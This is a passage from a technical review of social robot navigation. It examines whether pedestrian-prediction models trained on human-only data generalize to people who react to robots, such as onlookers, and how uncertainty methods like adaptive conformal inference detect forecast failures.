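The underlying problem is that the recordings only show what people do when there is no robot. In use, the robot needs to predict *p(y | x, r)*, the probability that people will do *y* next, given how everyone has been moving (*x*) and the robot's appearance and movements (*r*). In human-only data, *r* always has the same value, "no robot", so even a million recordings cannot show how people's behavior changes with *r*. Adding more examples of people stopping for other reasons would not help, because they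 don't show which robot movements make people stop or walk on.

Recording people around a robot supplies other values of *r*, but only the ones that robot produced. Suppose one robot steers away from people when they are 5 m away, and another drives to within 2 m of them and waits. In the same corridor with the same visitors, the first will record mostly people passing at a distance, and the second will record more people standing around a stopped robot. If a new policy trained on the first robot's recordings learns to drive closer, it will cause reactions that those recordings hardly contain.

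The cafeteria planners seem to have affected the people around them in this way. Trautman and colleagues write that the cooperative planner got people to cooperate by moving into the crowd, whereas the other planner kept to the walls. They inferred this from the robot's results and did not measure how patrons' paths differed. If they are right, recordings from the other planner would make the patrons look less cooperative than they were.

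Eiffert and Sukkarieh gave their predictor the robot's next planned position at every step and trained it on how individuals had responded. Their only recordings with a real robot came from a dairy farm, where a remotely controlled vehicle drove among herds of 20 to 150 cows. For people, they used drone videos of pedestrians, cyclists and skateboarders on a university campus.

Their trained network can also forecast how the cows would have moved if the vehicle had taken another path. Nobody can check such a forecast against the recording, because the herd responded only to the path the vehicle took. Likewise, if the robot stops and the visitor in the corridor stays to watch, the recording does not show whether she would have walked on if the robot had kept moving.

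## Tests of models trained on people when a robot is present

Tests with real robots have mostly found small errors, unlike the large ones the corridor case suggests. In a shopping mall, a robot that followed a model of human walking did not startle anyone. In a university lobby, predictors trained on human-only data were off by about 15 cm on average. Neither test counted onlookers, so these results do not contradict the corridor case.

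### A human walking model in a shopping mall

Shiomi and colleagues used the social force model to make their robot move aside for people roughly as a pedestrian would. They started with a version fitted to people walking among people, then refitted its repulsive force using data from the 14 people who had walked towards the robot. The strength of the force, *A*, was 0.62, compared with 1.13 between two people, and its range, *B*, was 1.07, compared with 0.71.

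These two differences largely cancel out. This version of the model uses a predicted distance in its formula, typically about 1 m in the head-on trials. At 1 m, the push is 0.28 from another person and 0.24 from the robot. The two are equal at about 1.3 m, and at 2 m the robot's push is about 40% stronger. Without refitting, the model would have overstated how strongly people avoid this robot by only about 13% at the typical distance.

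In a controlled test, 25 people walked towards the robot from 18 m away. Each person met the robot both when it used the social force model and when it used a planner that assumes people keep a constant velocity and looks for an efficient path without collisions. With the social force model, the robot began to move aside when the person was about 8 m away, but with the other planner it turned much later and the person did most of the avoiding. The average closest distance was 0.87 m with the social force model and 0.76 m with the other planner, and participants rated the robot higher on all three questions when it used the social force model.

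Shiomi and colleagues then ran each system for two hours among ordinary visitors to the mall. Two coders watched the videos and marked an encounter as unsafe if the person seemed to fear a collision and abruptly changed speed or direction. They marked none of 160 encounters with the social force model and 6 of 168 (3.6%) with the constant-velocity planner. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.030), although the social force model's true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

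This is good evidence that a model of human walking can handle ordinary avoidance around a robot. But it doesn't show much about how the model handles onlookers, because someone who stood in front of the robot for a minute would count as safe as long as she made no sudden movement. In the 2011 mall trial, the coders also found no unsafe encounters, but the robot was far slower than the simulation had predicted.

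The result is also weak evidence about forecasting. Shiomi and colleagues state that they used the pedestrian model to make the robot move like a person, not to predict what people would do. The two systems differed mainly in how early the robot gave way. The robot also had its backup safety check, and after the refitting, its model was no longer based on human-only data.

### Predictors in a university lobby

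In *A Study in Zucker*, Day and Karamouzas (2023) tested forecasting directly. They recorded six graduate students walking around a TurtleBot 2, a wheeled robot 42 cm tall, in a lobby about 6 metres square. The robot's maximum speed was 0.5 m/s, according to the journal version of the paper (Day and Karamouzas, 2024).

The students set off after a countdown and walked between cones in one of seven layouts. In one layout, three students walked side by side across the robot's path. The robot either drove in a straight line at constant speed or used one of two controllers designed to avoid people. The controllers were CADRL, a policy learned by reinforcement learning, and NH-TTC, which uses the predicted time to a collision. The recordings cover 309 walks and total 25 minutes.

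Day and Karamouzas trained two neural-network predictors, Trajectron++ and SocialVAE, on a human-only UCY scene. Each predictor took 2 seconds of movement as input and forecast the next 3.2 seconds. For comparison, they used a rule that projects each person's motion forward at their latest velocity.

| Predictor | Average error (ADE) | Final error (FDE) | Forecasts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.20 m | 0.40 m | 1 |
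| Trajectron++ | 0.16 m | 0.31 m | Closest of 5 |
| SocialVAE | 0.15 m | 0.30 m | Closest of 5 |

Day and Karamouzas expected the constant-velocity rule to outperform neural networks trained on people, but concluded that the networks generalize adequately to indoor encounters with robots. The errors are small, though the comparison favours the networks because they had five attempts per person and the rule had only one.

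The table also can't show whether the robot made people harder to predict. Day and Karamouzas recorded the students without the robot too, but published prediction errors only for the runs with it. They also compared the lobby with the UCY recordings, and found that the neural networks improved on constant velocity by much less in the lobby. Some of what the networks had learned from human crowds may not apply around a robot, but the students' walks were also simple, which left less room for improvement.

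### Whether the lobby had onlookers

Day and Karamouzas do not report anyone stopping to watch the robot, and their design gave the students little reason to stop, since everyone had a marked destination and a signal to start. A walk took about 11 seconds on average, and each student's times had a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 1.5 seconds. Brief hesitations might not show in those figures, but long stops must have been rare.

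The robot also can't have stayed new to the students for long. Each took part on one day and did about 50 walks, most of them with the robot in the lobby. Most of the data therefore come from people who had already seen the robot many times that day, and their interest in it may have faded.

The robot did affect how the students walked. When three of them walked side by side and the robot crossed their path at an obtuse angle, they averaged between 0.99 and 1.05 m/s, depending on the controller, compared with 1.13 m/s without a robot. Small forecast errors therefore don't mean that people walked as if the robot were absent, because someone who slows by about a tenth and keeps going is still easy to forecast.

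Day and Karamouzas found no significant differences between their three controllers, two that tried to avoid people and one that drove straight, on any measure of people's speed, time, path or safety. But when two students swapped places and the robot crossed between them, people slowed significantly for the two avoiding controllers and not for the one that drove straight. Day and Karamouzas suggest that people could more easily tell where the straight-driving robot was going, and adjusted to it early. With only six participants, this explanation is tentative, but it raises the possibility that accurate forecasts are not enough for a robot to fit in among people.

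### People avoid a small robot less strongly

The same study contains evidence that human-only data misrepresents how people respond to a robot. For each pair of walkers, Day and Karamouzas calculated *τ*, the time until they would collide if both kept their current velocity. They then calculated *g(τ)*, which compares how often each value of *τ* occurs between real pairs with how often it occurs between random pairs who were not interacting. From this they derived an "interaction energy":

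$$E(\tau) \propto \log\frac{1}{g(\tau)}$$

If people avoid a value of *τ*, it occurs less often than it would by chance, so *g* falls below 1 and the energy rises. If a value never occurs, *g* is zero and the energy is infinite.

The energy between people in the UCY recordings rises towards infinity when a collision is less than 0.3 seconds away, but between the students and the TurtleBot it levels off. The students were more willing to head towards the robot at the last moment, probably because it was small, slow and easy to avoid. Day and Karamouzas had expected people to be more cautious with a robot.

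This is a small, controlled example of concept shift. Shiomi and colleagues found a much smaller difference with their 120-cm robot, which they attributed partly to the robot being closer to a person's size. Day and Karamouzas warn that their result may not hold for larger or faster robots.

### A robot that acts on the forecasts

Letting a predictor trained on human pedestrians steer a real robot is a more demanding test, because the robot's movements affect the people whose movements the predictor has to forecast. Stratton and colleagues did this in the tower-building trials. One of their five systems used the Human Scene Transformer, a neural network trained on the UCY scene ZARA1. It produced 20 forecasts for each person, and the robot planned with the most likely one.

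Twenty times a second, the robot compared 2,000 candidate paths with the forecast and chose a movement that balanced progress towards its goal against respect for people's personal space. This is a stronger test than scoring the closest of several forecasts afterwards, because the robot had to act on one forecast before knowing what people would do. The system trained on human data did reasonably well in participants' ratings (see the earlier discussion of human-only data).

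The conditions were favourable, however. Cameras around the room gave the robot accurate positions, and it drove slowly among people who expected it. Stratton and colleagues saved every forecast and the command that followed it, which other researchers could use to check whether large forecast errors led to bad movements or whether the robot usually corrected itself in time.

### Prediction errors on the Bonn recordings

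Two results in *PeRoI* might seem to show a gap between human-only and robot-encounter data. In the first, adding the Bonn tracks to a predictor's training data reduced its average error on the human-only scenes from 0.20 m to 0.17 m and its final error from 0.39 m to 0.34 m.

That is a useful improvement, but it isn't evidence of better prediction around robots, because those scenes contain no robots. A simpler explanation is that the predictor had more examples of people walking. Even without the tracks recorded around a robot, the Bonn data has about seven times as many tracks as the whole ETH/UCY set has pedestrians.

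The second, more relevant result is from a predictor tested on the Bonn tracks, which had an average error of 0.28 m and a final error of 0.53 m. Each test trains on all the datasets except the one used for scoring, so this predictor appears to have learned only from the five human-only scenes. Its average error was 40% higher than the 0.20 m average error on those scenes.

The robots probably account for only part of this increase. They were present for about 17% of the Bonn tracks. If predictions without a robot present were as accurate as on the human-only scenes, the average error with one present would have to be about 0.67 m to produce the overall figure. This seems too high, because about two-thirds of the people near a robot hardly changed their path or speed. The Bonn pedestrians also walked faster than those in ETH, so misjudging their speed or direction leads to a larger error.

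However, the score may leave out the errors that matter most for onlookers. The Bonn team had deleted lingering and stationary tracks, so a predictor was not penalized for failing to forecast that someone would stop and watch for a minute. A better test would include the deleted tracks and compare the same predictor's errors with and without a robot at the same site.

### A learned force model with a robot term

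Agrawal, Ostermann-Myrau and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrians and Robots*, used the Bonn tracks to build a version of the social force model that *PeRoI* calls NeuRoSFM. It replaces the fixed formula for each force with a small neural network and adds the results:

$$F = f_{\text{goal}} + f_{\text{obstacles}} + f_{\text{people}} + f_{\text{group}} + f_{\text{robot}}$$

The first three forces come from the ordinary model. The fourth keeps group members together, and the fifth pushes people away from the robot. The network for the robot force was trained on tracks in which people visibly avoided a robot.

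The table shows the average displacement error with and without a robot force. All four versions leave out the group force, which made no difference on the Bonn data.

| Model | ETH | JRDB | Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary social force model | 0.616 m | 0.412 m | 1.118 m |
| Ordinary model plus a hand-made robot force | 0.616 m | 0.336 m | 1.117 m |
| Learned forces without a robot force | 0.506 m | 0.380 m | 0.753 m |
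| Learned forces with a robot force | 0.506 m | 0.217 m | 0.744 m |

On the Bonn data, the full learned model reduced the error by 374 mm, about a third. Only 9 mm of this came from adding the learned robot force to the other learned forces, and the other 365 mm came from learning the ordinary forces. Adding a hand-made robot force to the ordinary model reduced the error by 1 mm.

A robot force can improve predictions only when a robot is present, so an average over all the Bonn tracks understates its effect when one is there. If the whole 9 mm improvement came from the 16% of tracks that Agrawal and colleagues count as influenced by a robot, the error on those tracks fell by about 5 cm, which is still small compared with the overall error of 74 cm.

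Much of that error may come from the model's speed limit rather than the robot. Agrawal and colleagues limited pedestrians in the model to 1.34 m/s, although the average speed in the Bonn recordings was 1.51 m/s. The forecasts covered 139 frames on average, or about nine seconds at the camera's 15 frames per second. If the limit applied during the test, a person walking at the average speed would end up about 1.6 m ahead of the forecast position, and the error averaged over the whole forecast would be about 0.8 m.

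The JRDB column is better evidence for a robot force, since adding the learned force reduced the error by 43%. But this is hard to reconcile with only 28 of 1,786 tracks being counted as influenced. If the improvement came from those tracks alone, the error on each would have to fall by more than 10 m. Either the test used only some of the tracks, or the force improved forecasts for many people counted as unaffected. The second explanation is plausible because people in JRDB moved slowly near the robot.

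The test was also easier than a real forecast, because the model is given the direction of each person's goal. A robot in a corridor doesn't have that information about a stranger, and an onlooker's goal changes when she notices the robot. The robot force would push her away when she wants to approach. Agrawal and colleagues therefore make the robot the goal of attracted simulated people for five seconds, then restore their original goal.

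### When simulated crowds change their behaviour

In simulation, researchers can change the crowd while keeping the building and the robot the same. Chen and colleagues went to an extreme by making their robot invisible to everyone else. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes more moderate changes and tests whether the best controller for one group of pedestrians is also the best for another.

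The language model Gemini 3.7 Flash received 600 invented personal profiles, with details such as patience, time pressure and trust in technology. For each profile, it chose how the person would act in eight encounters with a robot. Fixed formulas then turned the answers into settings for a simulated pedestrian, including a preferred speed between 0.6 and 1.8 m/s and a preferred clearance from the robot between 0.3 and 1.2 m.

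Tan and colleagues grouped these profiles into eight overlapping populations, such as people in a hurry, cautious people and people with low trust in robots. They tested three controllers with each population in 312 encounters on pavements, at crossings and in narrow passages, 7,488 robot runs in total. They also repeated every encounter without a robot to measure how much the robot delayed each pedestrian.

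| Controller | Reached its goal | Hit a pedestrian | Ran out of time | Average delay to pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive: turns when a conflict is close | 90.3% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 1.25 s |
| Early yielding: pulls aside and waits | 81.5% | 5.4% | 13.0% | 1.06 s |
| ORCA | 87.8% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 0.65 s |

ORCA also hit walls or obstacles in 7.1% of runs, which explains why it did not have the highest success rate.

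The clearest comparison used the same 202 profiles twice, first with little or moderate time pressure and then with a deadline. Tan and colleagues ranked the controllers in each setting and counted how often two controllers switched order. This happened in 8.6% of comparisons when they ranked by the robot's travel time, 22.4% when they ranked by average pedestrian delay, and 23.9% when they ranked by the average of the longest 10% of delays.

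Under deadlines, the reactive controller and ORCA delayed people less than before, but early yielding delayed them more. A controller that seems considerate when people have time to spare may therefore be a poor choice for the morning rush. A company that compared controllers only by the robot's travel time could miss these changes in delay.

The exact rates call for some caution because Tan and colleagues counted any difference in pedestrian delay above 0.02 seconds, so some reversals may be too small to notice. In another test, they shuffled complete motion profiles between people before forming the populations, which should remove most systematic differences between groups. The order by average delay still reversed in 19.8% of comparisons, down from 28.4%. Many reversals may therefore depend on which individuals are in an encounter.

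The results also depend heavily on the rule that simulated pedestrians follow. On the encounters that all controllers completed under both rules, average-delay rankings reversed in 10.5% of comparisons when pedestrians followed ORCA and in 35.2% when they followed a rule based on visual cues. Under both rules, rankings changed more often for pedestrian delay than for robot travel time. That pattern is more credible than the exact percentages.

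*PopNavShift* shows that test results can depend on the crowd, but it does not test models trained on people, because all three of its controllers follow hand-written rules. The simulated people can continue, slow down, stop, yield, pass or detour, but none walks up to the robot out of interest. Tan and colleagues also say that their populations are synthetic and that they did not calibrate them on real people. Sigal and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a learned policy can do worse outside its training conditions. Their policies' success rates fell in denser crowds and larger spaces, though their crowds had no onlookers either.

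### How close these tests come to a direct one

A direct test would put a robot whose navigation model was trained only on human pedestrians among people who are free to stop and watch it, and measure what happens with those who do. None of the tests above does all of this.

| Test | Trained on human-only data | Did the model steer a real robot? | People around the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mall corridor | At first, then refitted to the robot | Yes | Ordinary visitors, with onlookers not counted |
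| University lobby | Yes, both neural-network predictors | No | Six students on set routes |
| Tower-building trials | Yes, one of five systems | Yes | 74 briefed participants with a task |
| Bonn prediction test | Apparently | No | Passers-by, with lingering tracks deleted |
| *PopNavShift* | No | No | Simulated people, none of them onlookers |

Agrawal and colleagues also came close to such a test. They put a learned policy on the Toyota HSR and asked people to approach, avoid or ignore the robot. When one man walked towards it, the robot stopped and turned to face him, then drove on after he turned away. This falls short of a test because the people were acting on instructions, the policy used the force model learned from robot encounters, and the paper describes a demonstration but gives no success rate.

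The number of people needed is one practical obstacle to a direct test. If 26% of passers-by stop to observe, as in the 2011 mall count, researchers need about 190 passers-by to see 50 onlookers. If only 2% stop, they need 2,500. At that lower rate, a trial with 160 encounters would include about three onlookers, too few to tell a good policy from a bad one.

### Whether onlookers are dangerous or just in the way

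Researchers running a direct test would also have to decide which failures to count, and the field has not settled whether onlookers are mainly a collision risk or an obstruction. Shiomi and colleagues take both positions. They expect people who approach on purpose to be careful, because those people have noticed the robot, but they added a backup safety check partly because of them. They also write that a model of such people will be indispensable once robots provide services to pedestrians.

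The argument from awareness has some support. Shiomi and colleagues began their work after seeing a man notice their robot late and jump aside, although it was already avoiding him. An onlooker has already noticed the robot, so this kind of surprise is less likely. In the corridor case, the visitor stands still in plain view and the robot has time to brake, so the result is probably a delay.

But people who are aware of a robot can still be startled by it. In one of the six unsafe cases in the mall, the pedestrian had begun to step aside before he got close. The robot waited, stopped and then started to turn, and he almost jumped out of its way. He knew the robot was there, but its movement apparently surprised him. An onlooker standing a metre away has even less time to react to such a turn.

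People who feel safe around a robot may also leave themselves less room. Day and Karamouzas observed several near collisions in the lobby, but no collisions, and the students tolerated shorter times to collision with the robot than people do with each other. Leaving less room works well with a small, slow robot whose movements people can easily predict, but it could lead to a collision if the robot starts moving just as someone steps in front of it.

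The heavier and faster a robot is, the more serious a mistake would be. Stratton and colleagues' two robots weighed 24.5 kg and 226.8 kg, and both were limited to 0.3 m/s. At that speed, the lighter one has a kinetic energy of about 1 joule and the heavier one about 10 joules. At 0.7 m/s, the preferred speed of the mall robot, the heavier one would have about 56 joules. A person in the way of the lighter robot mostly just hinders it, but a child playing in front of the heavier one could get hurt.

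For a slow, light robot with a reliable emergency stop, obstruction is probably the more common problem. In *PopNavShift*, all three controllers ran out of time more often than they hit a pedestrian, which is consistent with this, although the crowds had no onlookers. For a heavier or faster robot, onlookers' awareness of the robot seems a weak reason to leave them out of the safety analysis, partly because people who know about a robot are not always watching it. Someone posing for a photo with her back to the robot knows where it is but can't see it start to move.

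## Detecting that people are not behaving as the model expects

A robot can detect that its forecasts are failing by comparing each one with where the person actually went, even if its training data contained no onlookers. Several methods use this comparison to trigger a warning. They can react within about a second when someone stops, but they give little information about why, and some end the warning while the person is still in the way.

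### The gap between forecast and position

Suppose the robot observes the visitor in the mall corridor four times a second and forecasts that she will keep walking at 1.3 m/s, but she slows at a constant rate and stops after one second. The table shows how far she falls behind her predicted position, using a forecast made just as she begins to slow.

| Time since she began to slow | Gap | Ordinary error |
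|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.04 m | 0.1 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.16 m | 0.2 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.37 m | 0.3 m |
| 1.00 s | 0.65 m | 0.4 m |

The last column uses the initial error sizes that *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes for forecasts one to four steps ahead. These values are for a simulator, so a real tracking system may have larger errors. With them, the gap stands out at the third observation, when a robot driving at 0.7 m/s has covered about half a metre.

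The robot has to keep older forecasts and check them too, because checking only the forecast for the next observation would not work here. If the predictor keeps extending her latest movement, each new forecast already includes most of her slowing down and is never off by more than about 8 cm.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If engineers set the limit so that ordinary walkers exceed it 10% of the time, a robot that checks ten people four times a second will get about four false alarms every second. A useful method therefore has to collect evidence over several observations.

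### Confidence in the model of a person

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, collect this evidence in a single number, *β*, which expresses how well the robot's model explains a person's movements. The model assigns a score *Q* to each step *u* that a person at position *x* could take, and makes high-scoring steps more likely:

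$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}}$$

A large *β* means the person almost always takes one of the best steps, while a *β* near zero makes all steps about equally likely. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of *β*. After each observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely the person's step was under that value of *β*, then rescales the results to add up to 1. When low values of *β* become more probable, the forecast spreads over more of the floor and the robot leaves more room.

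Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone's model did not include, the drone that updated *β* almost always kept a safe distance, and it reached its goal faster than drones with *β* fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster.

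Whether the method notices an onlooker depends on the score. In Fisac and colleagues' example, the score is

$$Q(x,u) = -\lVert u\rVert - \lVert x+u-g\rVert$$

which is minus the length of the step and minus the distance that then remains to the goal *g*. For a person 10 m from her goal, a 1 m step straight ahead scores −1 − 9 = −10. Standing still scores 0 − 10 = −10, exactly the same.

Suppose the robot starts by assigning equal probability to *β* = 10 and *β* = 0.05, and the person can stand still or take a 1 m step forward, back, left or right. If she steps sideways, the probability of *β* = 10 drops from 50% to less than 0.01%. If she stands still, it rises to 71%, and to 85% after a second observation. So a robot using this formula would quickly lose confidence in its model when someone turned off her path to approach it, but would gain confidence while someone stood and watched.

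A score based on squared distances can fix this. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) use one in their example in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. If we apply their formula to the position after each step, walking ahead scores −82 and standing still scores −100, so a stop lowers the confidence. They also give a sudden stop by someone checking a phone as a reason for using such methods.

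Lu and colleagues mainly made forecasting faster. They report that robots using earlier versions moved slowly because forecasting took so long, and dealt with at most two people. Their version simulates many copies of each person in parallel on a graphics processor, each copy with its own goal and value of *β*, and produces 125 forecasts a second. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) instead reduces the range of *β* to two values, one high and one low, which engineers choose according to how much unexpected movement they want to allow for.

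All of these methods forecast that people will walk to some goal. When the visitor stops to watch, low confidence makes the forecast vaguer but doesn't add the robot to her possible goals. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the robot, whereas an onlooker is by definition reacting to it.

### Unfamiliar situations and a fallback controller

A robot can also check whether a situation resembles its training data, without waiting for a forecast to fail. In *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes*, Yildirim and Ugur (2022) trained a simulated robot on demonstrations of driving around people. Their controllers are conditional neural processes, networks that take a few observed points of a movement and output a probability distribution for the rest of it.

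They also trained a novelty detector made of two more networks. One has fixed, random settings, so its outputs are arbitrary. The other is trained to copy those outputs, but only for situations in the demonstrations. Their outputs therefore match in familiar situations and usually differ in unfamiliar ones. When the difference is large, a hand-written controller based on the social force model takes over until the situation looks familiar again.

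This detector would probably miss a single onlooker. It receives only the positions of people and the goal at one moment, so a visitor 2.4 m ahead produces the same input whether she is walking past or has stood there for a minute. The demonstrations also used single pedestrians standing still, so one person standing near the robot closely resembles them.

The detector is more likely to flag a ring of spectators as unfamiliar. But the fallback controller helps little there, because the social forces from an evenly spaced ring of people roughly cancel out in the middle. That leaves the force pulling the robot towards its goal, and people are standing in that direction too.

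The detector therefore responds to covariate shift, whereas the onlooker problem is mainly one of concept shift.

### An unpredictability score for each person

Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, give each person a separate score, so that one odd pedestrian does not make the robot cautious around everyone. They started from Chen and colleagues' learned policy and changed how the simulated people walk:

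$$a = (1-\rho)\,a_{\text{ORCA}} + \rho\,a_{\text{random}}$$

Here *a* is a person's velocity and *ρ* is the share of it that is random. Training began with ordinary ORCA walkers, and the maximum *ρ* rose in stages to 0.5. A separate network learned to estimate each person's *ρ* from up to five seconds of their speed and acceleration. The policy then incurs a penalty for coming closer to a person than *ρ* + 0.2 metres, which is 0.2 m for a perfectly regular walker and 0.7 m for someone with a *ρ* of 0.5.

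Pohland and colleagues tested the policy in 100 simulated scenarios with up to 20 people, who followed a mixture of three walking rules with no random movements added. The table shows the results as they added their changes one at a time.

| Policy | Success rate | Total collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74% | 153 |
| Trained with irregular walkers | 85% | 39 |
| Also given the unpredictability score | 75% | 84 |
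| Also rewarded for keeping more distance from unpredictable people | 87% | 28 |

Most of the improvement came from training with irregular walkers, which needs no detection. Adding the score made the policy worse until the reward trained it to use the score. The full version had a clearer advantage in the hardest tenth of the scenarios, where it spent 31% of the time in people's personal space, compared with 39% for the policy that had only the irregular-walker training.

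Pohland and colleagues also tried the policy on a TurtleBot with people who stood still or stopped in front of it. The ORCA walkers used in training kept moving, so both behaviours were new to the policy. They report that it classified these people as unpredictable and kept further away from them than the original policy did. They give no numbers, but this is one of the few tests of any detection method on people who stop.

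The score may also stay high for as long as the person stands there, because the network learned from people who were always moving. But someone waiting for a lift would get a high score too.

The robot's only response is to keep its distance, which Pohland and colleagues acknowledge works less well in tight spaces. If a person 0.6 m wide stands in the middle of a 2.5 m wide passage, a robot of the same width can leave at most 0.35 m between them as it passes, half the distance required at a score of 0.5.

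### Adaptive conformal inference

Conformal prediction puts a region around each forecast that should contain the person's true position at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In the basic method, engineers collect past forecast errors and find the distance that 90% of them stay below. A circle with that radius around each new forecast then contains 90% of future positions, provided that future errors resemble past ones, which they no longer do when people start to behave differently.

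Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the region as it goes along. It adjusts a working miss rate after each observation:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - m_t)$$

Here *α* is the target miss rate, *α*<sub>t</sub> is the working rate at observation *t*, and *γ* is the step size. The term *m*<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 otherwise. The next region must cover a share 1 − *α*<sub>t+1</sub> of past errors, so a lower working rate means a larger region.

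With a target of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, a miss changes the working rate by 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = −0.045, and a hit changes it by 0.05 × 0.10 = +0.005. Suppose the visitor stops and the next three forecasts miss.

| Observation | Working rate | Share of past errors the region covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Miss |
| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Miss |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | Miss |
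| 4 | −0.035 | No limit | Hit |
| 5 | −0.030 | No limit | Hit |

Once the rate falls below zero, the region covers every possible position, so the next forecast cannot miss. The rate becomes positive again after eight hits, which take two seconds at four observations a second.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After *T* observations, the actual share of misses is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}$$

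The working rate can't drift far below 0 or above 1. When it is below 0, no forecast misses, so it rises, and when it is above 1, the region is empty and every forecast misses, so it falls. The last term therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows, and the share of misses approaches the target. With the numbers above, there can be at most 12 misses in 100 observations, however people behave.

This result is strong, but it depends on regions of unlimited size, which a planner can't use because they would leave the robot nowhere to move. It also limits the total number of misses but not when they happen. In the example, all three come right after the visitor stops, when the robot most needs to predict where she will be.

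### A policy that uses the uncertainty

Yao and colleagues feed this kind of uncertainty to a learned policy that later papers call GenSafeNav. They adjust the radius of the region directly instead of the miss rate. With a target miss rate of 10%, each miss adds 0.9*γ* metres to the radius and each hit subtracts 0.1*γ* metres, where *γ* is the step size. For each person, the method runs three versions in parallel, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and picks among them at random, favouring those that have recently fitted the errors best.

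The policy receives the forecasts and their radii as input. During training, it also receives a penalty whenever the robot enters a region around someone's next two forecast positions or comes too close to the person. Training keeps the average total penalty per run near a set limit. This discourages risky behaviour long before a collision, which is rarer and so harder to learn from.

In the simulator, 20 people cross a 12-metre square without reacting to the robot. Yao and colleagues tested the policy in this setting and in three others that differed from its training. In the first, 20% of the people could walk at up to 2 m/s. In the second, everyone moved according to the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, people walked in tight groups.

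| Setting | Success, full method | Collisions, full method | Success, uncertainty as input only | Success, no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.93% | 2.93% | 94.08% | 92.67% |
| Some fast walkers | 87.17% | 12.75% | 76.96% | 74.19% |
| Social force model | 98.96% | 1.04% | 97.41% | 95.68% |
| Groups | 94.13% | 5.71% | 83.12% | 71.07% |

With fast walkers, giving the policy the uncertainty as an input added only about 3 percentage points, while training it to stay out of the regions added another 10. With groups, the two steps added about 12 and 11 points. As with Pohland and colleagues' score, the policy has to be trained with an objective that uses the signal. Almost every method did better in the social force setting than in the ordinary one, so it was not a hard test.

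The full method took 17.5 seconds to reach the goal in the ordinary setting, compared with 12.9 seconds for the policy without uncertainty. Engineers can shorten the time by allowing more intrusions. In a separate test, raising the cost limit from 0.4 to 1.2 cut the time from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds but lowered the success rate from 97.0% to 93.8%.

Yao and colleagues also trained the same method in a simulator where people avoid the robot, then tested it with people who ignore it. The success rate fell to 50.5%, and almost all the other runs ended in collisions. The adaptive regions were working throughout, so measuring uncertainty did not make up for training with people who always step aside. Training with people who ignore the robot worked whether or not the people in the test avoided it.

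### Regions that depend on direction

If a predictor misjudges a person's speed but not her direction, a circle large enough to cover the errors ahead of her also blocks the floor on either side, where the robot could pass. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circle with an ellipse. Past errors determine the ellipse's direction and proportions, and the adaptive update determines its size. The paper also bases the training penalty on the worst 5% of recent runs instead of the average run.

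They compared their policy with GenSafeNav in the ordinary setting and three new ones. In crossing flow, 11 or 12 people walk across the robot's route at about 1.8 m/s. In merging flow, people come from both sides and join in a narrow area. In the third setting, three-quarters of the people speed up partway through.

| Setting | GenSafeNav success | Li and colleagues' success | GenSafeNav collisions | Li and colleagues' collisions |
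|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.28% | 97.76% | 2.72% | 2.24% |
| Crossing flow | 70.64% | 77.68% | 26.80% | 21.36% |
| Merging flow | 77.36% | 84.80% | 19.92% | 13.28% |
| People speed up | 69.76% | 75.44% | 30.08% | 24.32% |

The ellipses account for about 5 points of the improvement in crossing flow, 4 in merging flow and 1 when people speed up. The rest seems to come from the changed training. The drop in GenSafeNav's own results is at least as informative. It had kept a success rate of 87% or more in all three of Yao and colleagues' shifted settings, so a policy that copes with some changes in behaviour can still do badly with others. Neither team tested people who stop to watch.

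Li and colleagues also checked how often the regions contained the person, against a target of 90%. In crossing flow, the circles for the next step contained 88% of people at step 10, 52% at step 40 and 91% at step 80. The ellipses contained 88%, 74% and 90% at the same steps. Coverage dropped in the middle of the run and then recovered, so an average over the whole run would not show how low it fell. They also cap the size of the regions so that the robot can still move, and note that this removes the guarantee.

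An ellipse probably helps less with a single onlooker. It starts as a circle and changes shape only as errors accumulate. If the visitor stops abruptly, causing errors of 0.33 m and 0.65 m along her path, the ellipse becomes only about 1.2 times as long as it is wide.

### The warning fades while the path stays blocked

A person who stands still is easy to forecast. If the visitor stops abruptly and the predictor extends each person's latest movement, its forecasts two steps ahead are wrong twice and correct after that. With Yao and colleagues' largest step size, the radius grows from 0.2 m to 0.56 m and then shrinks by 0.02 m at each observation. It reaches zero after seven seconds, although the visitor is still standing in front of the robot.

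Yao and colleagues observed this with a real robot. A person walked around it and then stood still behind it, and the region shrank to almost nothing in about three seconds. They present this as a strength because it keeps the robot from being too cautious, and the small region is a correct measure of forecast error. But a person who has blocked the corridor for a minute can have the same small region as a person walking predictably out of the way.

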